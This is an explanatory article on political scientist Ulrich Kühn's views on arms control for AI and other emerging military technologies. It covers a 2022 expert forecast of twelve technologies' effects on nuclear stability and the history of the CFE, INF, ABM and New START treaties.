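# Ulrich Kühn on arms control for artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies

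## Kühn's case that it is not too late to regulate new technologies

Ulrich Kühn is a political scientist who studies how states can limit weapons by agreement, and whether they can still do so for new technologies such as artificial intelligence (AI). At the University of Hamburg's Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy (IFSH), he heads the research area on arms control and emerging technologies, and a project of the same name that the institute runs with the German Foreign Office. According to IFSH's *Dr. Ulrich Kühn*, he previously worked for the Foreign Office, the university of the German armed forces in Hamburg, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (an American think tank) and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. He completed his doctorate in Hamburg in 2015. He works mainly on nuclear weapons policy and European security, and treats AI mostly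 as one military technology among several.

Kühn uses "arms control" to cover agreed limits on weapons or reductions in them, measures against their spread (non-proliferation) or use, and risk reduction. A standard example is New START, the 2010 treaty that capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. Verification means checking that a state keeps to an agreement, by inspection, sensors or data exchange. Under New START, American inspectors could visit a Russian base and count the warheads on a missile. Confidence-building measures make military activity more predictable without reducing weapons, as when European states notify one another weeks ahead of a large exercise. A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. A reactor that supplies a city with power can also produce plutonium for bombs, and software that sorts holiday photographs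 can be trained on other data to pick out tanks.

Dual-use technologies can still be regulated by agreement. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) drew lessons for AI from existing arrangements in nuclear security, chemical weapons, biosecurity and export controls, all fields in which dangerous materials or equipment also have peaceful uses. In the late 2010s, however, many officials doubted whether such arrangements could come in time for AI, drones and gene editing. These are called "emerging technologies", meaning technologies that are not yet mature or widely used but that people expect to have a major effect on peace and security.

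### The argument from past delays

In *Can We Still Regulate Emerging Technologies?* (2019), a short article for the Valdai Club, a Russian discussion forum, Kühn argued that it is not too late to regulate new technologies. Carnegie republished the article in May 2019. He opened with AlphaZero, the Google program that taught itself chess in under four hours and then did not lose any of its 100 games against a champion chess program. He thought the military potential of such advances was easy to imagine, and asked whether it was already too late to regulate them.

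According to Kühn, states have regulated weapons technology for three purposes: to limit human suffering, to keep certain actors from obtaining certain technologies, and to prevent nuclear war. The earliest effort he mentions is Pope Innocent II's 1139 ban on using crossbows against Christians. Preventing nuclear war is the most recent of the three purposes. Modern examples include the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons, which is meant to limit suffering; export controls on missile parts, which restrict access; and caps on nuclear arsenals, which are meant to prevent nuclear war. Rules to limit suffering can govern how soldiers use AI without restricting the technology itself. Rules on access have to restrict the technology, which is much harder when civilian firms everywhere use it.

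Kühn then addresses three assumptions he considers misleading. One, common at the United Nations, is that technologies now emerge much faster than earlier inventions did, so international rules cannot keep up. Kühn calls the claim about speed questionable. He concedes that rules probably cannot keep up, but replies that they did not keep up in the past either.

Kühn gives two examples of weapons that were regulated only decades after they appeared, and the dates support him. The United States exploded the first nuclear weapon in July 1945. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, opened for signature 23 years later, in July 1968, and entered into force in March 1970, after nearly 25 years. Germany first successfully launched a V-2, the first long-range rocket, in October 1942, and seven governments announced the Missile Technology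 Control Regime about 44 and a half years later, in April 1987. Kühn put this delay at "almost 50 years" in May 2019 and, more accurately, at "over 40 years" that October. The regime is looser than a treaty, and its members coordinate their limits on exports of missiles and missile parts. Kühn adds that the United States and the Soviet Union had to go to the brink of war over Cuba in 1962 before they could agree on a number of rules.

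Compared with that record, diplomacy in 2019 seemed early. The UN was already discussing lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, was looking at how 3D printing might help would-be proliferators. Kühn saw both as good signs. He was more worried that the United States, which had led international regulation since 1945, was withdrawing from multilateral diplomacy.

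The history shows that a rule adopted decades after a weapon was developed can still be worth having. The argument that AI is beyond regulation because it already exists would also have ruled out nuclear non-proliferation in 1946, when the bomb already existed.

Kühn's historical comparison does not prove that the wait was harmless. By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all followed the United States in testing nuclear weapons, and the drafters had to accept all five as nuclear-weapon states. The American arsenal alone had passed 30,000 warheads. During the longer wait for missile rules, Soviet Scud missiles reached Egypt, Syria, Iraq and Libya, North Korea learned to copy them, and Iran and Iraq fired missiles at each other's cities. Kühn's Cuban example also creates a problem for his argument, because the crisis happened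 during the delay he offers as reassurance. The fact that it ended without a nuclear war is little evidence of how long the world can safely wait next time.

Progress towards a treaty was not slow and steady over those 23 years. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work that compares AI with nuclear technology, notes that great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race just after the Second World War, and that influential figures considered giving up the American monopoly. Those plans failed. The review draws the lesson that a transformative technology can open a brief window for ambitious rules. If that is right, a long delay may be the result of missing that window, and "it took a long time before" offers little reassurance.

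Software may allow less time for regulation than bombs and rockets did. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a long-range missile needs engines and guidance equipment that few factories can make. Those bottlenecks slowed the spread of both weapons while diplomats negotiated, and later gave inspectors and customs officers something to look for. The advanced chips that developers need to train the largest AI models are also a bottleneck, but anyone who has a trained model's file can copy it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) treats earlier attempts to control encryption and network security tools through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement, as a warning. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that major military powers are developing AI weapons faster than technical safety research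 is advancing.

*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) recounts the UN talks on autonomous weapons that Kühn praised. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially harmful arms, first discussed these weapons in 2014, and a group of government experts has met every year since 2017. If a binding rule took as long from the 2014 discussion as the Non-Proliferation Treaty took from the first bomb, it would arrive in about 2039. At the pace of the missile regime, it would arrive around 2059.

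### Treaties, deterrence and escalation

Kühn also disputes the idea that new technology breaks old treaties. "We should not make technology the scapegoat of changed political interest," he argues. In 2019, some experts feared that New START could not accommodate hypersonic glide vehicles, which separate from a rocket and then manoeuvre towards their target at great speed. Russia also brought up American drones in the dispute that ended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Kühn replies that disagreements about new weapons are not new. He argues that governments that valued a treaty used to refer such problems to technical working groups and adjust the rules, but that by 2019 several governments had lost interest in doing so.

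Kühn's case soon gained some support. In November 2019 Russia showed its Avangard glide vehicle to American inspectors under New START's procedures, so the treaty covered a weapon that had been expected to strain it. But Avangard sits on a missile, which inspectors can count, and they have no comparable way to count cyber weapons or targeting programs. The example therefore does not apply to AI as easily as Kühn's general claim would suggest.

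Finally, Kühn disputes the belief that inherited strategic concepts still fit new technologies. Deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening a response. Escalation means an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and "horizontal" escalation means its spread to new places or fields. Both concepts developed around forces that an opponent could see. A state can move tanks or bombers to warn an enemy or reassure an ally. But states develop, store and use cyber weapons in secret, and Kühn argues that using them to send such signals carries a massive risk of unintended escalation. The victim may also not know who attacked, or how much the attacker meant to convey.

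He finds the same difficulty on a battlefield full of autonomous weapons, where it is hard to say which act counts as escalation if machines destroy machines and no person suffers, at least at first. The American strategists Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn worked out much of this vocabulary in the Cold War. Kühn suggests reading either of them with drone swarms in mind, and predicts that the reader will run into trouble immediately.

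A real case followed within weeks, in June 2019, when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the likely deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The parallel is loose because that drone was remotely piloted. Still, Trump applied the old idea of proportion and treated the loss of a machine as less serious than the loss of a crew. This suggests that leaders can stretch the old concepts further than Kühn's reading exercise implies, at least when they know who fired and have time to think.

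The more recent *Emerging technologies and the future of strategic stability* warns that several new technologies leave less time for decisions, which raises the risk of misperception in a crisis. It adds that widespread sensors, AI that processes intelligence data and precise conventional missiles may together endanger mobile nuclear launchers, even if no one uses a nuclear weapon first. A leader who fears losing those launchers has to consider conventional and nuclear forces together when thinking about deterrence. Kühn wants the classical concepts re-examined. He does not want to discard them, certainly not while states still rely on nuclear deterrence. He ends the article by saying that regulation is still possible but will need more creative thinking.

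### Hype, stagnation and advice to the European Union

Kühn (2019) returned to the subject that October in *Non-Proliferation and Emerging Technologies*, an interview with a European network of non-proliferation research institutes. IFSH was expanding with Foreign Office money and had just hired eight senior researchers. Kühn hoped to found a "Hamburg School" of thought on arms control and new technology.

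When asked how emerging technologies would affect arms control, Kühn said that nobody knew yet. He said 3D printing might change manufacturing as much as the assembly line did but matter little for the spread of weapons, and hypersonic glide vehicles might fill only a niche. The most serious possibilities he listed involved machine learning, the technique behind most current AI, which might make fully autonomous weapons possible and change how humanity thinks about and conducts war. He still disliked the "hype" about new technologies because it fed what he called a false impression among policymakers that they were too late to regulate them. In *Deterring or Spiralling?*, a later report from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto also find that alarmist accounts often exaggerate the risks of new technologies in general, but identify real, specific threats, including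 some to the nuclear forces that a state counts on to survive a first strike.

Kühn said that technologies sometimes stagnate for decades, "AI being one example." Funding and interest in AI did collapse in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, but the example was wrong as a guide to what was coming. It also fit poorly with the AlphaZero story that opened his own article five months earlier. General-purpose AI models now do skilled work in programming, mathematics and research that no system of 2019 could attempt, and they improve from month to month. The mistake matters to his argument because his reassurance that "sometimes political processes simply take time" is strongest when the technology moves slowly.

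Kühn advised the European Union to provide more and steadier research funding so that Europe could close the gap with the United States and China in fields such as quantum technology. He also wanted the EU to take seriously export controls, which require companies to obtain a licence before selling sensitive goods or knowledge abroad. He asked for controls that were streamlined and that had industry "on board and early on." He said the hard part would be restraining the dangerous uses of a technology while Europe still enjoyed its civilian and military benefits.

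Kühn did not explain why industry should be involved early, but a likely reason is that a licensing office has to describe what it controls, and the firms that build a new technology know best what it can do and who wants to buy it. Those firms also have an interest in narrow controls, so consulting them early can weaken a rule as well as make it more precise. T.wai, a research institute in Turin, gives a more detailed version of the idea in *Reforming export control regimes*. It proposes forward-looking risk assessment, regular reviews and structured engagement with non-state actors, all within the existing multilateral regimes.

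### Actors, timing and the nature of the technology

Kühn returned to the question with Heather Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, with whom he has also proposed informal rules of military behavior. They edited a 2025 special issue of the *Journal of Strategic Studies* that grew out of two 2023 workshops, in Washington and Hamburg. According to IFSH's *Governing the Impact of Emerging Technologies*, the contributors used historical case studies, comparisons and new data sets to study responses ranging from multilateral agreements to one state's deterrence policy. They concluded that the success of governance depends on a complex mix of the actors, the timing of regulation and the nature of the technology.

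The summary does not rank the three, but older cases suggest how each can matter. Actors mattered for the missile regime, which could start with seven governments because they controlled much of the relevant trade. A similar group for AI would have to take into account private companies, which build the leading systems.

Early bans on new weapons have had mixed results. At The Hague in 1899, states agreed to ban the dropping of explosives from balloons for five years. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, aircraft had improved, and France, Germany and Italy opposed an extension. By the end of the First World War, every major belligerent had bombed enemy cities. Governments banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them in battle, and that ban has held, partly because armies saw little use for the weapon. Even an early rule that fails to cover later weapons can be built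 on. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 outlawed explosive bullets, and Britain later produced a bullet that expanded instead of exploding, but the declaration gave other governments a basis for banning the new bullet in 1899.

The nature of a technology affects what rules can control. Plutonium is scarce and hard to make, while a computer program is easy to copy and conceal.

This supports Kühn's 2019 conclusion that regulation remains possible, and his insistence that politics matters, since actors are one of the three factors. But it qualifies his reasoning. He answered worries about timing by pointing out that rules had always been late, and worries about technology by pointing to political will. Neither answer is enough if timing and the nature of the technology help to decide whether governance works. A government with strong political will could still start too late, or find nothing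 about the technology that it can check.

*Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke?* (Nelson 2025), a related article published in the same journal in January 2025, examined cyber weapons, hypersonic glide vehicles, armed drones and lethal autonomous weapons. Reed College lists Alexander Montgomery as Amy Nelson's co-author. Whether the article belongs to Kühn and Williams's special issue is unconfirmed. At about that time, the journal also ran another special issue, on whether new technologies will let major powers undermine each other's nuclear retaliatory forces. *The End of MAD?* (Glaser 2025) introduced that issue.

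Nelson and Montgomery ask whether each of the four technologies favors the defender and whether others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If both are true, a state can protect itself without frightening its neighbors into arming. They find that all four technologies have the potential to contribute to strategic stability, which is more hopeful than most writing on the subject and fits Kühn's complaint about hype. They consider this outcome more likely if the technology spreads and arms control limits the qualities of weapons instead of their numbers. For an autonomous weapon, that would mean agreeing on what the machine may decide for itself, which is harder to write into a treaty than a ceiling of 1,550 warheads.

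## A 2022 expert forecast of twelve military technologies

Kühn based his 2019 case on history and his own judgment. For *Negative Multiplicity* (2022), he, Favaro and Renic surveyed 30 experts about how twelve technologies might affect nuclear stability and the conduct of war by 2040. The German Foreign Office funded the study, and IFSH published it. The title refers to their finding that technologies people usually study one by one would have mostly harmful effects, which would arrive at the same time and sometimes resemble one another.

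Four of the twelve technologies are uses of AI: command and surveillance, weapons, cyber operations, and information warfare. The others are two uses of quantum technology, anti-satellite weapons, hypersonic weapons, directed energy weapons (lasers, microwaves and particle beams), physical and cognitive enhancement of soldiers, and synthetic biology.

### How the survey worked

The forecast used a method adapted from RAND, an American research organization, in which experts score how mature a technology is and what it might do. The experts answered between September and November 2021, then discussed the first results in small groups.

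The experts rated maturity on a readiness scale from 1 to 9. A score of 1 means researchers have observed the basic principles, and a 4 means the technology works in a laboratory. Scores from 7 to 9 mean deployment, from a prototype shown in realistic conditions to a system proven in them. Each expert scored the United States, Russia and China separately for 2021, 2030 and 2040.

Of the 54 questions about each technology, 39 required an impact score from 0 ("to no extent") to 5 ("to a very high extent"). These 39 covered three outcomes. Arms race stability is the absence of incentives to enlarge or improve a nuclear arsenal. It weakens if, say, Russia orders more missiles because it fears that American defenses could stop the ones it has. Crisis stability is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. It weakens if a leader believes that waiting another hour means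 losing the ability to retaliate. The questions on both kinds of stability covered two pairs of rivals, the United States with Russia and the United States with China.

The third outcome is humanitarian principles, meaning the moral and legal limits on force in war. These principles require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain, take precautions and avoid unnecessary suffering. The questions about this outcome covered every state and armed group.

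Most of the impact questions came in pairs. For example, experts rated how far a technology could improve the information available in a crisis and, separately, how far it could make that information worse. A technology could score high on both, and the authors compared the average scores.

The survey produced about 8,000 scores. An expert who rated everything would have given 576, but experts could skip technologies they did not know well, so on average about 14 experts rated each technology.

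### What the experts expected of AI

The experts expected all twelve technologies to be deployable in all three countries by 2040, and about half of them by 2030. They rated AI for cyber operations as already deployable in 2021, and agreed completely on its readiness scores for 2030 and 2040. They expected every technology to weaken at least one of the three outcomes, and six to weaken all three: AI for weapons, cyber operations and information warfare, and anti-satellite, hypersonic and directed energy weapons.

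AI for command and surveillance, which sorts intelligence, watches for attacks and suggests responses, was the exception among the AI uses. The experts expected it, on balance, to strengthen both kinds of stability, because a leader who sees clearly what an opponent is doing is less likely to escalate by mistake. It might also help check compliance with agreements. But operators may accept a machine's conclusion uncritically, opponents may feed it false data, and faster analysis may make leaders feel they have less time. The experts expected the overall effect on humanitarian principles to be negative. Better information could help an army spare civilians, but a biased or badly tested system could endanger them and leave nobody clearly responsible.

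That favorable verdict is weaker than it looks in the report's summary table, which uses only the words "strengthen" and "weaken". AI for command and surveillance was the most neutral of the twelve technologies, with positive and negative averages close together. The verdict is also open to doubt in the crises that matter most. *Emerging technologies and the future of strategic stability* points out that very few real nuclear crises exist for such a system to learn from, so developers may have to rely on simulations and war games.

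The experts worried that AI-enabled drone swarms and long-range munitions could help one side destroy the other's nuclear forces or command posts. They also feared that flawed targeting data would lead to civilian deaths, and that armies risking fewer of their own soldiers would find it easier to go to war. Some saw a benefit for smaller American allies, which could use such weapons to deter a larger neighbor.

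AI for cyber operations finds and exploits weaknesses in networks faster than people can. The experts feared attacks on nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and systems through which leaders receive warning, decide on nuclear use and transmit orders. The same tools could find and repair weaknesses in those systems before an enemy exploited them. Civilians were at risk because an attack on a military target can spread through connected networks to hospitals and power grids.

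In the annex's discussion of information warfare, the experts doubted that a faked video of a president ordering a nuclear strike would cause one, since several checks would have to fail first. They found it more plausible that a long campaign of fakes would leave a leader's advisers divided over what to believe, or that an alarmed public would press the leader to act quickly. They also saw a danger for arms control, because governments may have less trust in genuine images used to check a treaty if they know that such images can be faked.

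The reasons do not always fit the outcome the forecast was meant to measure. The forecast defines arms race stability in terms of nuclear arsenals, but the questions under that heading covered military advantages, American spending priorities, regional stability and existing agreements. One of the main reasons for marking down AI weapons was that the United States would spend more on them. That is evidence of a race in AI weapons, but a further argument is needed to show that such a race leads anyone to build more nuclear warheads.

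### Why the most harmful group is so mixed

The authors then used k-means clustering to group the technologies by their scores. In this method, the researcher chooses the number of groups, and the algorithm starts with a random center for each. It assigns every technology to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its members, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. With five groups, the algorithm produced the following result.

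| Group | Technologies | Harm to arms race stability | Harm to crisis stability | Harm to humanitarian principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetic and non-kinetic warfare | AI for information warfare, anti-satellite, directed energy and hypersonic weapons | Medium to high | High | Medium |
| Militarized AI | AI for command and surveillance, weapons and cyber operations | Low to high | Medium | Low to medium |
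| Human enhancement | Physical and cognitive enhancement | Low | Medium | Medium to high |
| Militarized quantum | Quantum technology for command and surveillance, and for protecting or breaking into systems | Low to medium | Low | Low |
| Weaponized biotechnology | Synthetic biology | Medium | Low to medium | High |

The experts' scores grouped AI for information warfare with missiles and lasers rather than with the other AI uses. A program that makes fake videos and a hypersonic missile have almost nothing in common as engineering, but the experts' comments describe how both could affect a leader in a crisis. Anti-satellite weapons could destroy the satellites that warn of a missile launch, directed energy weapons could blind sensors, and hypersonic missiles could reach command posts deep inside a country with little warning. Fakes could make true reports hard to recognize. All four technologies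 threaten the information, time or communications that a leader needs in order to hold back. The crisis questions covered these threats, so similar scores are to be expected.

The groups deserve only moderate confidence. The algorithm had 48 scores for each technology but only twelve technologies to sort, and it always returns as many groups as requested. The researchers tried different numbers and judged five a reasonable fit. The five groups scored below 0.5 on a standard test of how compact and separate groups are, where 1 is the best possible result.

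### What the authors infer for arms control

Favaro and colleagues doubt that addressing one technology at a time, as diplomats usually do, will work for technologies that mature together and interact. If a laser and an anti-satellite missile can both blind an opponent, banning the missile still leaves the laser available. Favaro and colleagues suggest designing controls with several technologies in mind and aiming them at harmful effects.

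Their precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defenses against long-range missiles. Ellison and colleagues explain why limiting defenses made sense. A state with good defenses might strike first and count on them to stop whatever the victim could still fire back. Fearing this, the other side builds more missiles to get through. The two governments therefore limited both defenses and offensive launchers. The treaty allowed each side two defensive sites with 100 interceptors each, later reduced to one site, and a parallel agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers. The limits on defenses lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

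The experts' comments describe a similar spiral among today's weapons. Russia and China want hypersonic weapons partly to get past American missile defenses. The United States may spend more on directed energy weapons to stop them, and Russia and China may respond with still more offensive weapons. A bargain limiting both hypersonic weapons and the defenses against them would closely follow the 1972 model.

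AI fits the model less well. In 1972 each side could watch the other's launchers and interceptor sites from space, but nobody can count targeting software that way. A linked agreement might still reduce the danger by limiting the missiles that would strike the targets such software finds, without limiting the software itself.

The forecast that the three powers will develop these technologies at a similar pace has mixed implications for arms control. Governments that expect a rival to catch up may prefer to keep racing, and the authors warn that even a mistaken belief in coming parity could have this effect. But a state that is losing its monopoly has to consider that an enemy will have the weapon too, which can make limits more attractive. The 1972 agreements support the more hopeful view, since they came after the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers of long-range missiles. Another obstacle,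 according to one expert, is that AI surveillance may give a state more information about its rival than a treaty would, and so make the treaty seem less necessary.

According to the 2022 forecast, it could also soon be too late for preventive limits, because all twelve technologies may be deployable by 2040. This warning is more urgent than Kühn's 2019 reminder that rules have usually come late, since late rules cannot keep a weapon from entering service.

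### How much weight the forecast can bear

Each impact question asked how far a technology *could* have some effect, but the summary of results states that all twelve *will* weaken stability or human security. An expert may have given a high score to a serious harm they considered possible but unlikely. The questions also leaned slightly towards harm. Seven of the 39, including those on disarming first strikes and inhumane injuries, had no matching question about a benefit. If these seven counted towards the totals, they would have made the results more negative.

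The authors found all 30 experts through their own professional networks, and all came from Western Europe and North America. The authors acknowledge that many effects rated as good for stability were simply good for the United States and its allies. For example, an American analyst may find it reassuring that American AI can follow Chinese missile launchers, but a Chinese analyst could see the same system as preparation for destroying them and might give it the opposite score.

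A later survey by Ellison and colleagues drew on a wider group of 25 experts from Europe, North America, South Asia, East Asia and South Africa. It covered three ways technology could upset nuclear deterrence: helping a state strike first, disrupting command and control, or protecting the forces that would strike back. Only 24% of respondents gave AI one of the two highest impact scores for first strikes, compared with 68% for hypersonic weapons. But 66% gave AI one of those scores for disrupting an opponent's targeting and its analysis of incoming attacks. These experts apparently saw AI more as a way to confuse an opponent than as a weapon that could win a war in a single strike, which supports the 2022 forecast's concern about information warfare.

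The two surveys differ on directed energy weapons. The 2022 experts put them among the most harmful technologies. In the Hague survey, only 14% rated them highly for first strikes and 5% for disrupting targeting and analysis. The authors consider the technology too immature for a firm judgment. Both surveys are small. With 25 respondents, one person's answer changes a percentage by four points.

Ellison and colleagues also report that in several closed discussions, senior American officials could not name a specific Chinese military AI program behind their concerns about stability. The report nevertheless treats the fear itself as dangerous, because a government that expects a decisive enemy breakthrough may act rashly in a crisis. It advises European states to limit AI in decisions about the use of force, partly to signal good intentions to China. *Emerging technology and nuclear security*,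 a 2021 study by Onderco and Zutt based on a survey of 85 experts and interviews with 14 decision-makers, likewise found that new technologies raise nuclear risk but can also create openings for disarmament.

The dates in the 2022 forecast are its least reliable part. The study acknowledges that asking about 2040 may have nudged the experts towards that year, and it cites earlier research in which experts predicted progress in AI no better than laypeople. In its own study of technology and arms control, BASIC (2024), a think tank that works on nuclear risk, avoided timelines where it could because they change. It listed signs of rapid progress to watch for instead.

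The survey closed a year before ChatGPT appeared. Its experts rated four uses of AI as separate technologies, each with its own obstacles. A single general-purpose model can now write attack code, summarize intelligence and produce propaganda, so progress in one use tends to bring progress in the others. The readiness scores are therefore dated, but the paper's argument against regulating one application at a time is stronger.

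Events in 2025 and 2026 allow a partial check of the forecasts, and the one on cyber has held up best. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organizations. *Emerging technologies and the future of strategic stability* reports that the United States has acknowledged using cyber capabilities against Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and against Venezuela in January 2026. This does not show that AI was involved. On command and surveillance, Rakotoarimanga writes in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (2026) that all three major nuclear powers are building AI into their command structures.

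Information warfare was tested in a crisis the survey did not cover, the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. A faked video of a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft spread widely online. The two nuclear-armed states agreed to a ceasefire within days, so the fake did not prevent restraint, but nobody can tell from one case what a better-timed fake would do.

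The clearest case involving AI in weapons is Ukraine's drone attack of June 2025 on Russian air bases, which destroyed bombers able to carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine's security service said some drones had switched to AI guidance after losing their signal. The attack was close to what the experts feared, a cheap conventional weapon damaging part of a nuclear arsenal, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. *Emerging technologies and the future of strategic stability* notes that new technologies have not yet contributed to nuclear escalation in that war, and suggests that they may give states useful options short of it. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and Russia had no reason to fear that it was about to lose its whole arsenal. The experts were asked about a crisis between the United States and Russia or China, so their forecast remains untested.

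## What earlier agreements taught him about verification and political will

Kühn's views on new weapons draw on his long study of older agreements. In his doctoral thesis, *Cooperative Arms Control in Europe (1973–2014)* (2015), he asked why the post-Cold War agreements limiting armies in Europe collapsed. He published it, largely unchanged, in 2020 as *The Rise and Fall of Cooperative Arms Control in Europe*. His answer is mainly political. The agreements worked while Moscow and Washington both had strong reasons to want them, and those reasons weakened from the mid-1990s.

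The failed Cold War talks fit this explanation. From 1973 to 1989, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact held 47 rounds of negotiations on cutting forces in central Europe without reaching an agreement. The Soviet Union had the stronger conventional forces and saw no reason to give up its lead. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, needed to spend less on the military and wanted economic cooperation with the West. Inspectors could have counted tanks in 1975, but Moscow did not accept on-site inspections on its own territory until 1986. New talks opened in March 1989 and produced a treaty in 20 months.

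### What the European agreements required

The new agreement was the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) of November 1990. It set equal limits for each bloc on tanks (20,000 each), armored vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Regional sub-limits made it harder to mass equipment for a surprise attack. Each state reported what it had and where, and the others sent inspectors to check the report against the actual equipment. By 1997, according to an assessment that IFSH published, the treaty had eliminated 58,000 weapons and led to about 3,000 inspections. Kühn puts the number of weapons destroyed at about 70,000.

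Other agreements covered activity that a count of tanks would miss. Under the Vienna Document, states announce exercises of 9,000 or more troops at least 42 days ahead and invite observers to the largest ones. The Open Skies Treaty let states fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over one another's territory. In *The Role of Conventional Arms Control in Euro-Atlantic Security*, Kühn (2013) treated all of these agreements as parts of one system, which he already described as decaying.

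The CFE treaty balanced two blocs, and one of them dissolved within eight months of the signing. At a 1999 summit in Istanbul, the parties agreed on an adapted version. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the adapted version required a host state's explicit consent, or a UN Security Council resolution, before another country could station forces there. Russia also made political commitments to withdraw forces from Georgia and Moldova, and NATO members refused to ratify the adapted treaty until it had fully done so, which it never did. Russia suspended the original treaty in December 2007 and fought a war with Georgia the following August. It withdrew from the treaty in 2023, and NATO members suspended their participation in response, according to NTI, an American organization that works on nuclear threats.

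Kühn holds both powers responsible. He argues that Moscow never accepted the loss of its empire, and that its wars in Georgia and Ukraine violated principles underlying the agreements. After the Cold War, Washington used its strength to build European security around NATO and kept a comparatively small role for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which included Russia. Russia came to see the result as unequal and kept asking to renegotiate it.

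In *Why Arms Control Is (Almost) Dead* (2020), Kühn adds that both governments tied one disputed issue to another, so that a quarrel over Russian troops in Georgia could block limits on tanks across Europe. Yet his thesis shows that such links can also help. In the 1970s, Moscow wanted recognition of Europe's borders and Washington wanted talks on troop numbers, and each agreed to the conference the other wanted. The troop talks failed, but Moscow's conference produced the 1975 Helsinki accords.

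In *Arms control without arms to control?* (2019), Kühn argues that the United States made the CFE treaty irrelevant by insisting on the Russian withdrawals. The American diplomat Nicholas Burns had defended that position in 2005, saying that a state's right to decide whether foreign forces may stay on its soil was a basic principle of the treaty. Burns had a point, because ratifying a rule about host consent while Russian troops remained in Moldova without it would have weakened the rule from the start. But refusing to ratify still did serious harm, because it left the whole continent with a treaty designed for two blocs.

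In *From Capitol Hill to Istanbul*, Kühn traces the American position to congressional debates of the early and mid-1990s, when many Republicans distrusted Russia, arms control and the Clinton administration's handling of NATO enlargement. He returned to the subject in *The End of Conventional Arms Control and the Role of U.S. Congress* (2019). When the Senate approved a change to the treaty's regional limits in 1997, it attached conditions and objected to Russian forces stationed in neighboring states without their full consent. The same objection reappeared two years later in the Istanbul commitments.

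### How the nuclear treaties ended

In 2022 Kühn compared three decades of nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow with the two decades of crisis that followed. He examined whether the two governments kept arms control separate from their other disputes, whether both American parties supported it, and whether new missiles or missile defenses seemed to give one side an advantage. He concluded that arms control succeeded only when all three factors were favorable.

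| Treaty | What it limited | Main means of checking | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Defenses against long-range missiles | Each side's own satellites and sensors | The United States withdrew in June 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections of bases and factories | The United States withdrew in August 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating |
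| CFE, 1990 | Five types of conventional weapon in Europe | Data exchange and inspections | Russia withdrew in 2023 and NATO members suspended participation |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed strategic warheads, missiles and bombers | Data exchange, inspections and satellites | It expired on 5 February 2026 |

Two accusations of cheating show how far the willingness to protect arms control declined between the 1980s and the 2010s. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited. The two sides kept negotiating during the dispute and signed the INF Treaty, and Moscow eventually admitted the violation and dismantled the radar. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned, and in 2019 it left the treaty. Kühn blames Russia for the violation and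 the Trump administration for giving up on bringing Russia back into compliance. He thinks China also influenced the American decision, because the treaty kept the United States from matching China's intermediate-range missiles.

Kühn particularly emphasizes the end of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. George W. Bush's administration withdrew because it wanted defenses against states such as North Korea and Iran, and Russia was too weak to impose serious consequences. When President Putin presented new Russian weapons in 2018, he described them as a response to the withdrawal.

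New Paradigms Forum's *Leveraging Strength into Peace* disputes this view of 2002. It argues that arms control remained reasonably healthy, since the two countries signed another treaty on strategic warheads within months. It also argues that Russia had never kept all its 1991–92 promises to cut shorter-range nuclear weapons. The second point counts against any account that says the decline began with Washington. The treaty is weaker evidence that arms control was healthy, because it contained no verification and did not specify which warheads each side had to remove.

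Kühn also sees a lasting change in American politics. The Republican presidents Nixon, Reagan and the elder Bush could rely on Democratic support for agreements with Moscow. Since the late 1990s, Republicans have opposed much of what Democratic presidents negotiated, and a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. No Republican administration since 1991 has both negotiated a verifiable nuclear treaty with Moscow and brought it into force.

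New START lasted longest. The European Leadership Network's *In Russia's perceived war with the West, arms control is collateral damage* recounts that inspections stopped during the pandemic and that Russia refused to let them resume in the summer of 2022, months after invading Ukraine. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The inspections had worked for a decade before a political decision ended them. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia had used in 2021. Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, note that the treaty's expiry left nuclear arsenals without enforceable limits for the first time since the 1970s. They consider bilateral agreements inadequate now that China may have 1,500 warheads by 2035.

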